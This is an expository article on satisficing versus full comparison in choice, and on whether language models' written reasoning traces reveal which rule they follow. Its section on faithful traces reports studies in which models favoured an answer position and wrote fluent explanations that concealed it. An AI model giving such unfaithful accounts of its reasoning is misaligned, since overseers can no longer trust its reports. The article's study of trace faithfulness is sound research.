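# Satisficing and exhaustive comparison in the reasoning traces of language models

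## The two choice rules and the written reasoning that might reveal them

Satisficing means examining options one at a time and taking the first that meets a set standard. Full comparison takes more work because it means examining every option and taking the best. Economists and psychologists have long studied both rules in people. The rules are now relevant to large language models too, because many of these models write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning often reads like a search in which the model weighs one option, then another, then decides. Whether it can reveal the rule behind the choice depends on what each rule predicts and how closely the writing tracks the choice.

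### Two ways to buy a book

Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015), in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*, give the example of a traveller who wants a book before a flight. The traveller picks up books one by one, hoping for something funny, well reviewed and long enough to last the journey. A satisficer buys the first such book they find, while a full comparer looks through the whole shelf and buys the best one.

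Suppose the shelf holds four books in the order A, B, C, D, and the traveller would score them 4, 7, 9 and 6 out of 10. A satisficer with a standard of 6 puts A back and buys B without opening C. A full comparer examines all four and buys C.

To state the rules formally, call the set of options in one choice the menu, and number its members a₁, a₂, …, a_K in the order of examination. Let v(a) be the value of option a to the chooser, and let r be the reservation threshold, the value at or above which a satisficer stops and accepts the option in hand. Then:

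- Satisficing: choose a_k, where k is the smallest number for which v(a_k) ≥ r.
- Full comparison: choose the option on the menu with the highest v(a).

The order of examination matters to the satisficer and makes no difference to the full comparer, ties aside.

The satisficing rule must also specify what happens when nothing on the menu reaches r, and theorists differ on this. In Osborne and Rubinstein's *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (2023), an employer interviews candidates in alphabetical order and hires the last one if none is good enough. The traveller in Aguiar and colleagues' example instead goes back for the best book already seen. Under this second version, a satisficer with a very high standard searches the whole menu and picks the best option, just as a full comparer would, so Aguiar and colleagues treat ordinary maximizing as a limiting case of satisficing.

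### Where the standard comes from

The satisficing rule goes back to the American social scientist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that economic theory assumed people could rank all outcomes and compute the best action. He saw no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity, and proposed a cruder scale on which outcomes are either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house, for example, might regard $15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as satisfactory. The seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, though both are satisfactory. Simon's first reply to this problem was that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before the next comes in, so the seller never gets to choose between the two prices. When people examine alternatives in sequence, the first satisfactory one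 can be treated as the one they select.

Simon called the standard an aspiration level and allowed it to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are not. Wall (2021), in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, breaks the idea into a sequential search, an aspiration level and a stopping rule, then lets the aspiration level and the number of options the chooser is willing to explore change. The formal rule above holds r fixed within a single choice, which keeps the rule testable but makes it somewhat less realistic.

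A fixed threshold can also be the best possible policy. Dean (2017), in *Search and Satisficing*, a set of lecture slides, derives it from the cost of looking. Let c be the cost of examining one more option, let b be the value of the best option so far, and let u be the unknown value of the next. Looking again is worthwhile as long as the expected improvement, E[max(u − b, 0)], is at least c. That expected improvement shrinks as b grows, so there is a single value r at which the two sides balance:

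c = E[max(r′ − r, 0)], where r′ is a fresh draw from the distribution of u.

Dean shows, by working backward from the last option, that the same r applies at every stage of the search. If book scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the expected improvement at r is (10 − r)²/20. A cost of 0.8 points per book gives a threshold of 6, and a cost of 0.2 gives a threshold of 8. With a threshold of 8, the satisficer on the four-book shelf passes over B and buys C, as it would after full comparison, but without opening D.

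The derivation assumes that the chooser knows the distribution of values and learns nothing new about it during the search. Simon worked out a similar optimum for someone selling a house, but doubted that real sellers could use it because it requires virtually complete information about future offers. A seller without that information starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers arrive. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, add that once the chooser's utility includes the costs of computation, the problem becomes standard maximization again. So the same early stop can come from a careful calculation about search costs or from a rough habit, and a record of the search shows the stopping rule more clearly than the motive for it.

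### Why final choices are not enough

Suppose an observer sees only which book the traveller buys, on many visits with different subsets of the four books on the shelf. The order is always alphabetical and the threshold is 6, but the observer knows neither. The traveller buys B whenever it is available, otherwise C, then D, and A only when there is nothing else. A full comparer who ranks the books B, C, D, A would make the same purchases, so the observer cannot tell from them that the traveller's real ranking is C, B, D, A.

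Osborne and Rubinstein prove that this always happens. They construct a preference ranking that produces the same choices as the satisficer. It places the satisfactory options first, in search order, and the unsatisfactory ones below them in reverse order, because their satisficer takes the last option when none is satisfactory. The result is strong because few patterns of choice are consistent with maximization. With three alternatives, there are 24 possible ways of choosing one option from every menu, and only six fit a preference ranking. A fixed-order satisficer always follows one of those six. Inconsistent choices would therefore refute full comparison as well as fixed-order satisficing.

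If the order can change from one choice to the next, we have the opposite problem, because satisficing can explain any pattern of choices. Suppose the traveller, facing the same three books on many trips, buys A on 20% of them, B on 30% and C on 50%. Satisficing explains this if all three books are good enough and the traveller happens to pick up A first on 20% of trips, B first on 30% and C first on 50%. The same explanation would work for any other percentages. Aguiar and colleagues prove that every set of choice frequencies has a satisficing explanation of this kind. Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Economic Insights from "Neuroeconomic" Data*, reach a similar conclusion for a broader class of search models. A person who picks x over y one day and y over x the next may not have noticed x on the second day.

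Some extra assumptions make the satisficing rule testable again. Aguiar and colleagues suppose that every option has some chance of coming first in the search and that the chooser is never indifferent between two options. Choice can then be random only among satisfactory options, and each of those must have some chance of being chosen from every menu that includes it. A chooser who picks b half the time from b and c, but never picks b when a is added, breaks the rule. But Aguiar and colleagues point out that data that pass this test could also come from a chooser who compares every option, is indifferent among several top ones, and breaks the tie at random.

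Knowing the options' values only partly helps an observer tell which rule was used. If C is worth 9 and B is worth 7, buying B rules out an accurate full comparison, but not one with a mistake in it. If the satisficer's threshold is 8 and the purchase is C, either rule could have produced the choice.

An experimenter can set the order in which the prompt lists the options, but a language model may not consider them in that order, or even one at a time.

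Economists responded to the problem by collecting data on how people choose as well as what they choose. In *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, Dean (2017) proposes using browsing histories to record which options a person looked at and in what order. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin recorded how students' provisional choices among sums of money changed as they deliberated, which is known as choice-process data. A language model's written reasoning looks like a ready-made record of the same sort.

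### Traces, logs and summaries

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. Some models write one because the user asks them to think step by step, others because their training rewarded or demonstrated such reasoning. In the bookshop case, a model might write that A is too short and that B is funny and long enough, then choose B.

When the model works as an agent, running searches or opening product pages, there is a log of its actions as well as a reasoning trace. The two are easy to confuse, but a log entry shows that the agent opened a page, while a sentence in the trace shows only that the model wrote it. If the product details were available nowhere else, an agent that opened two pages out of ten cannot have compared all ten products. This limit doesn't apply when the prompt contains the whole menu, because the model has every option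 as input before it writes its first word. Dean's car buyer, by contrast, does not know how good a car is before looking at it. If the trace never mentions option C, that is therefore weaker evidence that C played no part than an unopened page would be.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) separates the trace from the action by removing the final line, in which the agent names its move, and keeping everything before it as reasoning, including any moves the model mentions there. The traces cover 1,276 decisions and have a median length of 1,480 tokens (words or pieces of words).

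Users of commercial models often cannot see the trace. Anthropic's developer documentation states that the visible thinking text is a summary of the model's reasoning, never the raw chain of thought, and that many models omit even the summary by default. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, in which thought steps appear in time order alongside the model's function calls (requests to outside tools). Each step carries an encrypted representation of the reasoning state, and a readable summary is optional. The number of options counted in a summary depends on the summarizer as well as the model. A summary can drop options that the model considered and rejected, or reduce a long back-and-forth to one sentence, which makes a full search look like a short one.

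### Faithful and plausible traces

Even a complete trace is a useful record of search only if it is faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the process that produced the choice. A trace is plausible if a reader finds it coherent, sensible and convincing. A highly plausible trace can still be unfaithful. For example, a model might pick B because it is second in the list, then write a fluent paragraph about B's reviews.

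In 2023 Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice prompts so that the correct answer was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position, and their explanations never mentioned it. When the pattern pointed to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for that answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, altered the traces themselves. In the example Barez and colleagues give, deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a trace about the square root of 144 left the model's answer at 12, so the written step had little effect on the outcome. The models in the first experiment are several generations old, but the experiment is still directly relevant here because a hidden preference for a position can easily be mistaken for a stopping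 rule.

Barez and colleagues set out four conditions for a faithful trace. The steps must be causally relevant. The step "B is well reviewed" fails this condition if changing it to "B is badly reviewed" would not affect the choice. The conclusion must causally depend on the reasoning, not on some other factor that the reasoning conceals. The trace must be complete, disclosing every critical cause of the choice. It should also be sound, following proper standards of inference such as logical correctness.

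Barez and colleagues are not quite consistent about soundness. They call it less than a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason incorrectly, yet they describe the four conditions as jointly necessary. The looser reading is better for identifying a choice rule, because a satisficer who misjudges a book's length is still a satisficer. Completeness matters much more, though they accept a simplified account of the model's internal computation if it gets the important causes and their relations right. For a choice from a menu, the trace has to be right about which options affected the decision and what ended the search.

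Many researchers assume that a reasoning trace accurately describes the model's computation. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and found that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on this assumption.

Suppose a model choosing among the four books assesses A and B in its trace, then stops at B as good enough. A satisficer would leave that trace, but so might a model that weighed all four books and wrote up only two, or one that favours whichever option is listed second. Now suppose the model assesses all four in its trace and picks C. A model that compares every option should leave that trace, but so would a satisficer with a threshold of 9.5. The model might also have settled on C early and filled in the rest afterwards. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) investigates this possibility by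 making models answer partway through their reasoning. What may a reader infer about the choice rule when a trace shows a short search, or a full one?

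## What each rule should leave in a written search

Suppose a model has to choose one of six flats, listed from A to F and worth 5, 7, 9, 6, 8 and 4. A satisficer with a reservation threshold of 7 rejects A, accepts B and stops. Full comparison examines all six and picks C. To work out what each rule predicts, assume for now that the trace is faithful and that the model goes down the list, writing about each flat as it examines it.

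If the list is reversed, the satisficer rejects F and accepts E, which is worth 8, while full comparison still picks C. The satisficer's trace covers two of the six flats in either order, but they are different flats and lead to a different choice.

Raising the threshold to 9 makes both rules choose the same flat. The satisficer reads A, B and C, and takes C. With the list reversed, it reads F, E, D and C, and takes C again. The two rules then differ only in coverage, which is three or four flats for satisficing and six for full comparison.

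At a threshold of 10 no flat is good enough, so the choice depends on what the satisficer does when nothing qualifies. If it returns to the best flat seen, it picks C after examining all six, as a full comparer would. If it takes the last item, as Rubinstein and Salant assume in *A model of choice from lists* (2006), it picks F from the original list and A from the reversed one, neither of which an accurate full comparer would choose. But a language model with the whole menu in its prompt has little reason to take a poor flat because it comes last, so these tests probably won't distinguish a satisficer with a very high threshold from a full comparer.

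### Where the search stops

How many flats a satisficer examines depends on how common acceptable ones are. Suppose each flat has probability p of reaching the threshold, independently of the others. The satisficer chooses the flat in position k if the first k − 1 fail and the next one passes:

P(choice in position k) = p(1 − p)^(k−1)

It examines the flat in position k only if all the earlier ones have failed, which has probability (1 − p)^(k−1). Adding up these probabilities over a menu of n flats gives the expected number examined:

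1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(n−1) = (1 − (1 − p)^n)/p

If each option has probability p = 0.5 of being good enough, a satisficer examines an average of 1.97 options on a menu of six and just under 2 on a menu of twelve, while full comparison examines all six or all twelve. If the menu of six is in random order, full comparison picks each position about 17% of the time, while the satisficer picks the first position 50% of the time, the second 25% and the third 12.5%.

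The contrast is weaker for a demanding satisficer. With p = 0.1, it is expected to examine 4.7 flats out of six and 7.2 out of twelve, so a search that gets longer as the menu grows does not rule out satisficing.

These formulas apply when every menu is a fresh draw. If an experimenter keeps shuffling the same n flats instead, the average stopping position is (n + 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of acceptable flats. Three of our six flats reach a threshold of 7, so the average is 1.75. It rises to 2.33 for a threshold of 8 and 3.5 for 9.

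The chosen flat should also be the last new one examined, unless the list runs out. If any earlier flat had reached the threshold, the search would have ended there. This is one of two predictions that Dean derives for data on people's searches. Full comparison can produce the same pattern by chance, since the best flat on a shuffled list of six comes last one time in six. The chance of that happening on all five menus is one in 7,776. The count has to use the last new flat, because the choice appears again in the closing lines of almost any trace.

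Agents may also keep searching after they have found an acceptable answer. *KARL* (2026), which studies search agents trained with reinforcement learning, describes extra searches to confirm that a candidate answer meets every constraint. An agent looking for a flat might settle on B and then check the landlord's reviews. If the extra searches concern only B, they lengthen the log without adding options, and the agent may still be satisficing.

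Dean also predicts that the value of the best option so far affects whether the search continues. If the threshold is fixed, everything the chooser passes over must be worth less than everything it accepts. On the original list, the satisficer rejects a 5 and accepts a 7, so its threshold is above 5 and no higher than 7. If the same model passes over an 8 on another menu, a single fixed threshold cannot explain both searches. This test requires interpreting the model's wording only to identify which flats it examined, but the experimenter must also know what the flats are worth to the model.

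### Verdicts, order and revisits

A satisficer only needs to check each flat against the standard, for instance by noting that B will do because it is affordable and near the station. Full comparison has to rank the flats somehow, for instance by noting that C is larger than B for the same rent. *A Satisficing Choice Model*, a marketing study, checks options against a standard using what it calls a conjunctive rule. An option must meet every requirement, and a strength in one respect cannot make up for a weakness in another. Satisficing does not require this rule, since a chooser could trade off rent, size and location in a single score and stop at the first flat that scores 7 or more.

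Comparative wording is also poor evidence of full comparison. A satisficer takes the first flat that meets its threshold, so its choice is always the best flat it has examined. A model that stops at B can therefore truthfully write that B beats A. A full comparer, meanwhile, can score all six flats against a common standard and pick the highest without writing any direct comparisons.

A model's stated reason for ending a search is weaker evidence still. *HypoSpace* (2025), a benchmark in which models try to list every hypothesis that fits some observations, classifies these reasons by keyword, counting phrases such as "should cover" as claims of sufficiency and phrases such as "all possible" as claims of exhaustion. On a logic problem with 40 valid hypotheses, GPT-4o claimed systematic coverage after finding nine. Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro gave reasons closer to sufficiency and also missed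 many hypotheses. These are older models on a single problem, but the result suggests judging coverage by counting the options in the trace, not by the model's claim to have covered them.

Reversing the list gives stronger evidence, because a model that compares every option accurately has no reason to change its choice. Rubinstein and Salant call this property order invariance. Language models often lack it. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) found that reversing the stated order of values in logic puzzles shifted models' answers towards the solution that a search in the new order would reach first.

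A change of choice does not establish satisficing, though, because a bias toward the second option listed would produce B and then E, just as a threshold of 7 does.

Choices alone also can't distinguish satisficing from every exhaustive procedure. Rubinstein and Salant show that satisficing is equivalent to maximizing with only two grades, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, when the chooser breaks ties among satisfactory options in favour of the first. A model could read all six flats, mark B, C and E as suitable, and take whichever suitable flat comes first. It would choose B from the original list and E from the reversed one, and it would match the satisficer on every other ordering too. The test therefore needs some record of the search, to show whether the model read all six flats or stopped after two, as a satisficer would on either of these lists.

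Revisits look like a sign of comparison, because a satisficer with a fixed threshold has no reason to return to a rejected flat until the list runs out. *Testing Models of Consumer Search using Data on Web Browsing* (De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest, 2009) uses this prediction to test the basic search model on shoppers' browsing records.

However, the number of revisits depends on how a model writes out its search as well as on its choice rule. A model that compares every flat could keep a running favourite and compare each new flat with it, which on our menu means returning five times to a flat already assessed. It could also write down six scores and return once, to C. If the best flat came last, it might not return to any.

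### When stopping early is the best policy

In the bookshop example, the cost of looking further determined the optimal threshold. Caplin, Dean and Martin extend the calculation to cases where one attempt to assess an option may not be enough. Let c be the cost of an attempt, q the probability that it reveals the option's value, and F the distribution of values. The threshold r solves

c/q = ∫ (v − r) dF(v), integrating over all values v above r.

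Suppose the flats' values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, like the book scores. A cost of 0.45 with q = 1 then gives a threshold of 7, so this optimal searcher stops at B, as our satisficer did. If an attempt succeeds only half the time, the effective cost doubles and the threshold falls to about 5.8. The equation doesn't include the size of the menu or the number of flats left.

An experimenter could distinguish an optimal searcher from one with a fixed threshold by making the descriptions harder to read and checking whether the threshold drops. Simon's aspiration level can also adjust to experience, so a drop would indicate optimal search only if it were roughly as large as the equation predicts.

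So far the flats have looked the same before inspection. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solves the problem for options that differ in advance. The options are closed boxes, and box i costs cᵢ to open and holds a reward x with its own distribution Fᵢ. If opening a box takes no time, its reservation price zᵢ solves

cᵢ = ∫ (x − zᵢ) dFᵢ(x), integrating over all rewards x above zᵢ.

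The best policy is to open the closed box with the highest reservation price, and to stop once the best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed. The chooser then takes the best reward found.

This policy permits revisits, so the chosen option need not be the last one examined. Suppose three flats have reservation prices of 9, 8 and 6. The first is worth 7, which is less than 8, so the chooser examines the second, which is worth 4. The first flat's value of 7 exceeds the third's reservation price of 6, so the chooser goes back to the first without examining the third. If all the options have the same reservation price, the rule reduces to the fixed threshold and there are no revisits.

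The order of a Weitzman search can also be surprising. In his example, a company is looking for a cheaper way to make a product and can develop either of two technologies first:

- Alpha costs 15 and takes one period. It saves 100 or 55, with equal probability.
- Omega costs 20 and takes two periods. It saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing.

At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. The company should still develop omega first, because a big success with omega would end the search. That plan is worth 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha. Allowing for the delays, omega's reservation price is about 58 and alpha's about 56. A trace that begins with a long shot may therefore record a sensible search. Reversing the list should not affect a chooser who follows this rule, because the reservation prices set the order, except when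 they tie.

Weitzman's rule suits a shopping agent that sees rents and photographs on a results page and then decides which listings to open. It is harder to apply when the full descriptions are already in the prompt. The rule also assumes that opening a listing reveals exactly what it is worth. Sato and Shirakawa (2024), in *Feasible Search Behavior*, drop this assumption and let inspection give only partial information. In their basic model, a single arrangement of information makes every feasible search pattern and every search order optimal. An analyst who infers search costs or thresholds from stopping points assumes that inspection reveals everything, but a one-line remark about a flat in a reasoning trace doesn't guarantee that it did.

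### Falling thresholds and searches of fixed length

de Lara and Dean (2024), in *Rational Choice Overload*, put several stopping rules in a common framework. After each inspection, the chooser compares the best option so far with a threshold that can depend on what they have seen and how many options remain. When the search ends, they take the best option seen. If each inspection is more tiring than the last, the optimal threshold falls as the search goes on.

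Learning can lower it too. De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest (2015), in *Search with Learning for Differentiated Products*, model a shopper who starts with a belief F about the range of values and gives that belief a weight W. After t options, with b the best so far, the expected gain from another look is

W/(W + t) × ∫ (v − b) dF(v), integrating over all values v above b.

The fraction shrinks with every option because the shopper relies less on the initial belief and more on the options already seen, none of which is better than b.

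With W = 2, a cost of 0.09 per flat and an initial belief that values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the threshold is 8.36 after one flat, 8.10 after two and 7.88 after three. This rule produces a revisit only on the reversed list. On the original list, the chooser reads A, B and C, then takes C. On the reversed list, E's value of 8 is just below the threshold when the chooser first reads it. D is worse, but after D the threshold drops below 8, so the chooser goes back to E.

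Caplin, Dean and Martin point out that a falling threshold cannot explain a chooser who accepts a 7 early in one search but continues with an 8 in hand at a later stage of another. It can explain a chooser who passes over an 8 early in one search and accepts a 7 late in another.

Learning can also make a bad option end the search. In an example from de Lara and Dean, a customer in a record shop does not know how good the shop is. After several bad records, the customer may decide that the rest are probably no better and leave. With a fixed threshold and known values, only a good option or the end of the list can stop the search. So if the search in a trace stops right after a poor flat and the model returns to an earlier one, learning is a better explanation than a fixed threshold.

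A chooser might instead decide in advance how many options to examine, then take the best of them. If values are spread evenly over a range R, examining k + 1 options instead of k raises the expected best value by R/((k + 1)(k + 2)), a formula that De los Santos and colleagues use for prices. If flats range in value from 0 to 10, the fourth adds an expected 0.50 and the fifth adds 0.33. At a search cost of 0.45 per flat, the chooser should therefore examine four. The same cost gave the one-at-a-time searcher a threshold of 7.

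On the original list, the fixed-number searcher reads A to D and returns to C. On the reversed list, it reads F, E, D and C, and takes C, the last one examined. A satisficer with a threshold of 9 would leave the same trace there. The two rules leave different traces when an excellent flat appears early, because the satisficer stops at that flat and the fixed-number searcher reads on to the fourth. On shuffled menus, the fixed-number searcher chooses the last flat it examines only one time in four.

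A fixed time limit works in much the same way, and the searcher can return to any option examined before the deadline. For a language model, the limit might be the number of tokens it can use for reasoning. A model that writes a long paragraph about each flat will then cover fewer flats, regardless of their value. An experimenter can test for this by lengthening the descriptions without changing the values, though a searcher that weighs effort against expected gain might also stop sooner if longer descriptions take more effort to assess.

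In one of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, the chooser continues as long as each option is better than the one before, and at the first decline takes the previous option. The chooser reads A to D on the original list and chooses C, and reads F, E and D on the reversed list and chooses E. A reader could easily mistake this rule for satisficing because the searches are short and the choice depends on the order, but the rule uses no standard.

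Deleting an option reveals this rule. If D is removed from the reversed list, the chooser goes straight from E to C, sees an improvement, and ends up with C. Removing an unchosen flat never changes the choice of a satisficer with a fixed threshold, or of a chooser who compares all the flats accurately.

### Full coverage without accurate comparison

Some rules examine every flat without fully comparing them. In elimination by attributes, the chooser takes one requirement at a time, striking out every flat that is over budget, then every remaining flat that is too far from work, and so on until one is left. The trace mentions all six flats in the first round and only the survivors in each later round. The chooser always judges flats against cutoffs, so the verdicts resemble a satisficer's, but they cover every flat. The choice can depend on the order of the requirements, but not on the order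 of the flats. For example, if only B and C remain, and C is too expensive while B is too far away, checking rent first leaves B and checking distance first leaves C.

In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, the chooser keeps a current favourite and replaces it only when a new option is better by more than a set bonus. With a bonus of 2, the chooser on the original list keeps A when it reads B, then switches to C and stays there. On the reversed list, it switches from F to E and then keeps E, because C is only one point better. The chooser reads all six flats both times, so order can affect the choice even when a trace covers every option.

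Full comparison can also go wrong through simple misjudgement. Caplin, Dean and Martin model a chooser who examines everything but sees each value with a random error. With their choice of error distribution, the probability of choosing flat i is

exp(vᵢ/s) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/s),

where vᵢ is the flat's true value and s sets the size of the errors. With s = 1, the chooser picks C 63% of the time, E 23% and B 9%. A single choice of B could therefore be a mistake by a full comparer. Over many trials, reversing the list would leave these percentages unchanged as long as the errors do not depend on position, and the trace would still cover all six flats. Revisits are unrestricted. The chooser's provisional favourite should also sometimes change to a worse flat, which cannot happen when a chooser judges each flat correctly and always keeps the best so far.

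The table compares these rules for a faithful trace and a search that follows list order unless the rule sets a different one. The last row shows how strong each signature is as evidence and marks the weak ones.

| Rule | Choice is the last new option examined | Part of the menu unexamined | Stopping depends on values seen | Reversing the list can change the choice | Verdicts against a standard | Revisits |
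|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing, or cost-optimal search with one fixed threshold | Yes, unless the list runs out | Yes, unless the list runs out | Yes | Yes | Usual | Only if the list runs out |
| Weitzman's rule with unequal options | Often | Often | Yes | No, ties aside | Possible | Allowed |
| Falling threshold | Often | Often | Yes | Yes | Usual | Allowed |
| Fixed number or time limit | Sometimes | Yes, if the limit comes first | No | Yes | Not needed | Allowed |
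| Stop at the first decline | No, unless the list runs out | Often | Yes | Yes | Not needed | One, to the previous option |
| Elimination by attributes | Only by chance | No | No | No, ties aside | Yes, one attribute at a time | In every later round |
| Favourite with a bonus | Only by chance | No | No | Yes | Not needed | To the current favourite |
| Full comparison | Only if the best is last | No | No | No, ties aside | Possible | Allowed |
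| Full comparison with errors | Only by chance | No | No | Not systematically | Possible | Allowed |
| **Weight as evidence** | Weak in one trace, stronger over many menus | Strong in an agent's log, weaker in a trace when the prompt holds the whole menu | Strong if the values are known | Strong against accurate full comparison, weak as proof of satisficing | Weak | Weak |

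## How people's searches were recorded and tested

Final choices rarely reveal how people searched, so an experiment that Caplin, Dean and Martin published in 2011 gave people a financial reason to show their best option so far at every moment.

### Paying for the provisional choice

The subjects were New York University students choosing among sums of money, which meant the experimenters knew what every option was worth. Students almost never choose wrongly between plain dollar amounts, so each option was an arithmetic problem written out in words, such as "seven plus three minus two". Simple problems had three operations and complex ones had seven. Each menu held 10, 20 or 40 problems. The amounts averaged about $4 and never exceeded $35. The instructions included a graph of their distribution, so the students knew what they could expect from looking further.

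In an ordinary version of the task, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option 38% of the time overall, and 65% of the time when the menu held 40 complex problems.

The main experiment had 76 students and 1,066 menus. Each round began with an option worth $0 already selected, and students could switch to any other option at any time for up to 120 seconds. The computer then picked a random moment and counted the option selected at that moment as the student's choice, so anyone who left an inferior option selected risked being paid for it. In a survey afterwards, 58 of the 76 students said explicitly that they had always kept their favourite selected.

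These choice-process data show each provisional choice a student made and when, but not the options the student worked out and rejected, so they cannot measure coverage. Cutting a language model's trace short and making it answer at once, a method called forced answer completion, yields a similar record.

The payment rule also affected the search. The random moment was more likely to fall early in the round, so students had less reason to keep looking. They missed the best option 43.6% of the time, averaged across the six combinations of menu size and complexity, compared with 33.7% in the ordinary version. Another 29 students, who had the ordinary payment rule and a two-minute limit, missed it 39.5% of the time. The time limit therefore explains some of the difference, and the payment rule probably explains much of the rest.

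### Switches to better options

If people assess options one at a time and keep the best so far, they should switch only to options worth at least as much as the one they hold. A student who moves from a $9 option to a $7 option breaks this rule. Caplin, Dean and Martin used a consistency index to measure how closely each student followed it. The index is the largest share of a student's observations that fits the rule. If four of a student's 50 observations would have to be deleted to make the rest fit, the student scores 0.92. Almost 70% of the students scored above 0.9.

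A student who rarely switches can get a high score by luck. Caplin, Dean and Martin therefore compared each student with 1,000 simulated random choosers who had the same number of observations in each round. Sixty-eight of the 76 students scored above the 95th percentile of their own simulations. On another measure, which weights each mistake by the dollars lost, only 62 did, because some switches to worse options were expensive.

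Someone who compares every option and keeps a running favourite would also switch only to better options. To distinguish exhaustive comparison from satisficing, we need to know what makes the search stop.

### Estimating the threshold

For each combination of menu size and complexity, Caplin, Dean and Martin assumed that the 68 students who passed the first test shared one reservation threshold r, which varied randomly from decision to decision. A student holding an option worth v dollars stops with probability

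P(stop) = Φ(v − r),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probability of stopping is 50% at the threshold and 84% one dollar above it. The estimate of r is the value that makes the observed pattern of stopping and continuing most likely.

Another switch shows that the student kept searching, but a student who doesn't switch again may have stopped, run out of time, or kept looking without finding anything better because they already held the best option. Caplin, Dean and Martin counted a student as having stopped only if they made no further selection, pressed the submit button, and held something other than the best option on the menu. The last condition excludes rounds in which a satisficer and someone who accurately compared every option would have made the same choice.

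The table gives the estimated thresholds and the share of observations that fit them. An observation fits if the student continued below the threshold or stopped above it.

| Menu size | Threshold, simple | Threshold, complex | Fit, simple | Fit, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 | 90% | 81% |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 | 87% | 78% |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 | 82% | 78% |

Overall, a fixed threshold describes about 86% of observations for simple problems and 78% for complex ones, compared with 50% if people stopped at random. These figures somewhat overstate the fit because the thresholds were estimated from the same observations. The fit also varied widely between people. Six of the 68 students matched the rule less than half the time, though leaving them out barely changed the estimated thresholds.

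The thresholds are lower for complex problems, as optimal search predicts if harder problems cost more to assess. But they also rise with menu size, and the formula for the optimal threshold does not include menu size. In the ordinary version of the task, the threshold for simple problems was $10.05 on menus of 10 and $16.38 on menus of 40. For both to be optimal, assessing one problem would have to cost about 32 cents on the small menu and 6 cents on the large one, even though the problems were equally hard.

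Caplin, Dean and Martin suggest that people may search too much on large menus, or may be following a habit from everyday life, where they often don't know what is available and a larger menu gives them more reason to find out. A threshold estimated on menus of one size may therefore be wrong for another, and this could also be true of language models.

Experimenters can adapt both tests to choices between options whose values they do not know. Caplin and Dean (2010), in *Enhanced Choice Experiments*, work out which patterns of provisional choices would contradict each rule. Suppose someone choosing between flats A and B first selects A, then switches to B. If this person is a satisficer, B must be better than A, and A must be below the threshold, because otherwise the search would have stopped at A. Suppose the same person's final choice from A, B and C is A. A satisficer settles for an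 option below the threshold only after searching the whole menu, and would then have found B, which is better. The two choices together therefore rule out satisficing with a fixed threshold, whatever the flats are worth.

### Time limits, falling thresholds and errors

Students whose first selection was valuable stopped quickly, while those who made the most switches took much longer. This difference would be expected if students stopped once an option's value reached a threshold, but not if they searched for a set time and took the best option they had found.

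A falling threshold was a more serious alternative, because it would have been the best policy in the main experiment. As a round went on, further searching became less likely to affect the payment. If J(t) is the probability that searching from time t onward will affect the payment, the effective cost of assessing an option is divided by J(t), so the optimal threshold falls as J(t) does.

Caplin, Dean and Martin compared the two by looking at pairs of options where a student stopped at one and kept searching while holding the other. A fixed threshold implies that the option where the student stopped is always worth more, while a falling threshold implies this only if the stop came earlier in its round than the continued search did in its own. The fixed threshold's predictions were wrong 24% of the time, and the falling threshold's 32%. The students do not seem to have adjusted to the payment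 rule, which fits Simon's view of satisficing as a rule of thumb.

The last alternative was that students compared every option but made errors. For menus of 40 simple problems, fitting the students' choices required errors with a standard deviation of $3.54, almost as large as the average prize. Even with errors this large, the model predicted too few mistakes. On menus of 40 complex problems, students missed the best option 81% of the time and lost $8.30 on average, while the model predicted 44% and $2.48. The model also predicted more switches to worse options than the students made.

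About 53% of the students searched the screen mainly from top to bottom, and they did worse when the best option was far down the list. If they had assessed every option on the way down, each one they selected should have been worth more than all those above it. This was true about 92% of the time for simple problems but only 58% for complex ones, so they may have skipped some of the complex ones. In a separate experiment with 21 students and menus of mixed difficulty, people tended to go from simple problems to complex ones as well as from top to bottom. A list's order is therefore only a rough guide to the order in which people examine its items.

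### Returning to earlier options

Eye-tracking records the options a person looks at without selecting, which choice-process data leave out. In *Uncovering the computational mechanisms underlying many-alternative choice*, Thomas, Molter and Krajbich (2021) showed 49 people pictures of 9, 16, 25 or 36 snacks and asked which they would like to eat. Each person made 200 choices, then rated every snack from −3 to 3.

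People did not look at every snack, and the share they looked at fell as the menu grew. This rules out full comparison in the strict sense. 84% of the time, they chose the highest-rated snack among those they had looked at. They often looked back at snacks they had already seen, and did so more as the choice went on. A strict satisficer who stops before looking at every snack should always choose the last one they looked at, but people who stopped early did so only 44.1% of the time. This test is a little too strict, though, because it counts repeat looks as well as new ones.

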